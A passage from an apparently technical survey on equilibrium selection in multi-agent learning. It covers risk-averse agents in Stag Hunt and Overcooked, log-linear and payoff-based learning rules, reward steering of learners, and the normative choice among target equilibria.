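The threshold is 2/3 as τ approaches zero, 0.74 at τ = 0.1 and 0.92 at τ = 0.5.

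Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, accept this drawback to get agents that cope with unreliable partners. Their algorithm combines entropic risk with an entropy bonus. It computes an equilibrium at each stage of the game instead of leaving independent learners to find one, and with suitable settings that equilibrium is unique.

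They trained agents on a Stag Hunt played on a 9 × 9 grid, where joint stag pays 4 each and joint hare 2 each, and in a mismatch the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter 2. As a one-shot game this has a threshold of exactly 1/2, so any risk aversion makes hare the safer choice. The least cautious pairs settled on stag, with a team return of about 60, and the most cautious settled on hare, with about 20. (The paper's formula makes agents with a larger τ more cautious, but its experiments label the cautious agents with a small τ.)

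The researchers then made one partner take a fixed action some of the time. Cautious agents kept most of their return at every level of disruption, since hare gives the same return whatever the partner does. The returns of stag pairs fell sharply, but the researchers measured each pair against its own undisturbed return. A stag pair would have to lose two thirds of its return before it earned as little as a hare pair.

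The evidence for caution is stronger in Overcooked, because moderately cautious agents also did well with their training partners. When a partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60% to 80% of their return. The least cautious agents, risk-neutral agents and agents trained to find Nash equilibria all kept less than 40%.

### Choosing the target

Under some learning rules, the starting point does not affect long-run play. Zhang and colleagues (2024) extend several of these rules from one-shot games to games with many states. In log-linear learning, one player at a time revises its action, usually picking the better reply and occasionally making a mistake. As mistakes become rare, the players spend nearly all their time at the outcome with the highest potential. In the Stag Hunt this is joint hare, with potential 0 against −1 for joint stag. If a mistake that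 lowers a player's payoff by 1 is a tenth as likely as the better reply, they spend 89% of the time at joint hare and 9% at joint stag.

A rule by Marden and colleagues selects the outcome with the highest total payoff instead. A contented player repeats its action and rarely experiments, a discontented one chooses at random, and high rewards make a player more likely to become contented. Players following this rule spend most of their time at stag in the Stag Hunt and at mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. Pradelski and Young's rule selects only among equilibria, so it would select mutual defection. These results hold in the limit of rare mistakes and unlimited time.

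An outsider who controls the rewards can also choose which equilibrium the players reach. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (2024) describes a controller that learns a model of the players' dynamics and then adjusts their payoffs. The controller steered replicator learners to the stag equilibrium of a game with the same 2/3 threshold as the running game. In the running game, a bonus of slightly more than 0.5 for hunting stag is enough to move two players who start at an even mix toward stag, and the controller can withdraw the bonus once both players' probabilities of hunting stag pass 2/3.

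Unlike in the Stag Hunt, the players in Battle of the Sexes prefer different equilibria, so these methods can favour one player over the other. If only player 1 is fully prosocial, its threshold for A rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and under direct ascent the pair reaches player 1's favourite from 34.7% of evenly spread starting points instead of 50%. If only player 1 uses LOLA, with η = 0.1, the share rises to about 56%. If both players use LOLA with a small η, the boundary doesn't move. Optimistic learners can each keep playing their own favourite as long as the partner still occasionally tries it.

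Maximising the total payoff doesn't settle the choice either, because the total is 3 at both equilibria. If player 2's payoffs were measured in units a tenth the size, the totals would be 12 at A and 21 at B, and the rule would select B. Shcherbinin and colleagues leave the choice of target to whoever applies their method, noting that payoff dominance, welfare, fairness and robustness can conflict and that choosing among them is a normative problem.
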